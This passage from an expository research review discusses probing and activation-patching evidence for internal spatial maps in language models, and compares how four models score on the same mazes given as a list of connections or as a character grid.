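The drop from 75% to 60% may also overstate how much of the map was lost. Arghal and colleagues mostly used probes trained on activity from before the reasoning. If they did so here too, the map could still be present after the reasoning in a different format. The original grid also remains in the prompt, where the model can attend to it again without keeping a copy in the last tokens. The average error for the distance to the goal fell slightly, so the later tokens did not lose every kind of spatial information.

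It is also unclear how much the decoded map affects the model's choices. On average, 82.5% of the model's actions were optimal on the decoded map, compared with about 87% on the true grid. The decoded map was more informative about mistakes. Of the actions that were wrong on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map, as might happen if the model had misplaced the agent or the goal. But two of the four moves are often optimal on an open grid, so a wrong map would also match many actions by chance.

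Activation patching did not settle the question. Arghal and colleagues moved the agent or the goal in a 7×7 grid so that a different action became correct, then copied activations between the two versions. Copying them at a single layer never changed the model's action in 456 runs, whether they patched the grid tokens or the tokens they had probed. Copying them at all layers at once changed the action, but only at the grid tokens or at the token just before the answer.

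The success with all layers is weak evidence about the mechanism, because replacing every layer at the grid tokens is almost the same as replacing the grid in the prompt. The single-layer failures are also ambiguous. A patch at layer 15 of the grid tokens does not change what other tokens read from layers 1 to 14, and if the written reasoning stays the same, it still supports the old move. The single-layer results therefore provide no evidence that the model uses its map, but they do not rule it out. In TaxiGPT, by contrast, editing the location at one layer was usually enough to change the next move.

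### The same maze in two formats

How well a language model solves a maze depends heavily on how the prompt describes it. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave four language models mazes either as a list of connections, similar to the input of the purpose-trained maze solvers, or as a grid of characters. They asked for the path directly or told the model to think step by step first. The table gives the share of 50 mazes with 5×5 places that each model solved without seeing examples:

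| Model | List, direct | List, step by step | Characters, direct | Characters, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 86% | 34% | 34% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 78% | 0% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 14% | 74% | 16% | 30% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32% | 30% | 32% | 32% |

Three of the four models did much better with the list of connections, but only when they reasoned step by step. Without that reasoning, Gemini did better with the character grid. The list suits a written search because the model can look up the neighbours of one place, write them down and continue from there. The advantage may come from this written search rather than from a better map in the model's hidden states.

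Li and colleagues conclude that the models lack robust spatial world models and rely on format-specific methods. A model whose map did not depend on the format should solve the same maze about equally well in both formats, provided it can read both equally well. But the character grid may be harder to read for reasons unrelated to planning. If the walls lie between places, a 5×5 maze needs 11×11 characters, and the model has to convert character positions back into places. Li and colleagues also counted a path as correct only if it exactly matched one reference path, although some mazes had several routes. This could lower the scores in both formats, but it is unlikely to explain such a large gap between them.

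Their evidence comes only from the models' answers, as they acknowledge, so a model could still represent the maze internally and fail to use it. Arghal and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B chose an optimal action 97.3% of the time on 7×7 character grids, where they had labelled every row and column and made each cell exactly one token. Such details of the input may matter as much as the choice between a list and a picture, though the scores are not directly comparable because a whole path is harder to get right than a single action.
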